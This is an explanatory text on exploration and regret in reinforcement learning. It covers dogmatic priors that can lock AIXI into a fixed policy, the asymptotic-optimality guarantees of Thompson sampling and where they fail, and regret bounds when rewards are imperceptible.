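### Dogmatic priors

Even an agent that doesn't discount the future can keep incurring regret if it fears a permanent loss. Suppose the known arm pays 0.5 per round, and the agent believes that trying the unknown arm will end all rewards with probability ½ and otherwise pay 0.9 in every round. Trying the unknown arm is then worth 0.45 per round on average, so the agent takes the known arm forever. If the unknown arm is actually safe, the agent's regret is 0.4 per round.

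Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, generalise this to AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as its expected return stays above a chosen level ε. Most of the prior probability goes to environments that behave normally until the agent departs from the policy and then never give reward again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and these environments have probability above 1 − ε, departing is worth less than ε. Following the policy produces no evidence against these environments, because they differ from the normal ones only after a departure.

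A dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies to it. It can also be a simplicity prior, like AIXI's, which weights each environment by the length of its description in some programming language. Leike and Hutter show that an unfortunate choice of language can make the punishing environments the shortest to describe. Changing the language raises the bound on a forecaster's cumulative log loss only by a constant, but it can change which actions an agent ever tries.

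### What Thompson sampling guarantees

Thompson sampling, which acts optimally for an environment drawn from the posterior, eventually tries the unknown arm. In the example without random rewards, it has a 10% chance each round of drawing the hypothesis that the unknown arm is good, so it takes the known arm nine times on average before trying the other. Its expected total regret is 3.6 if the unknown arm is good and 0.4 if it is bad.

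*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, 2016) proves a much broader result, which allows the environment to have hidden states and depend on the entire history. The set of hypotheses must be countable and give the true environment positive prior probability, and the agent must discount future rewards. The agent must also follow each sampled environment's best policy for long enough to cover most of the discounted future before sampling another environment. Under these conditions, the expected difference between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero.

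This guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation onward. In the example with the feared loss, Thompson sampling tries the unknown arm after one round on average. If the danger is real, the agent earns nothing from then on. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could now earn anything. But compared with always taking the known arm, it loses 0.5 per round forever. To show that cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that the discounting meets certain conditions.

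The guarantee also fails if the true environment is missing from the set. In the bell example, Thompson sampling soon draws model 1 in almost every round and goes right.

### Hypotheses that no policy can tell apart

Exploration can't reduce regret if every action produces the same observations under both hypotheses. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example in which the agent never sees its reward. Under one hypothesis it should always take the first action, and under the other, the second. Its observations don't depend on which hypothesis is true, so the posterior always equals the prior. If the hypotheses are equally probable and the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one, every policy has an average regret of 0.5 per round.

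The essay restricts rewards to those that depend on differences the agent could in principle detect. Defining the reward as its expected value given what the agent knows would make both actions worth the same and regret zero by definition, but the agent would do no better by the original standard. The essay proves that for every reward that meets its restriction, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can weigh one of each. The essay derives a regret bound for such rewards when the agent can observe the state of the environment, the experiments have a limited expected length and no action does permanent damage.
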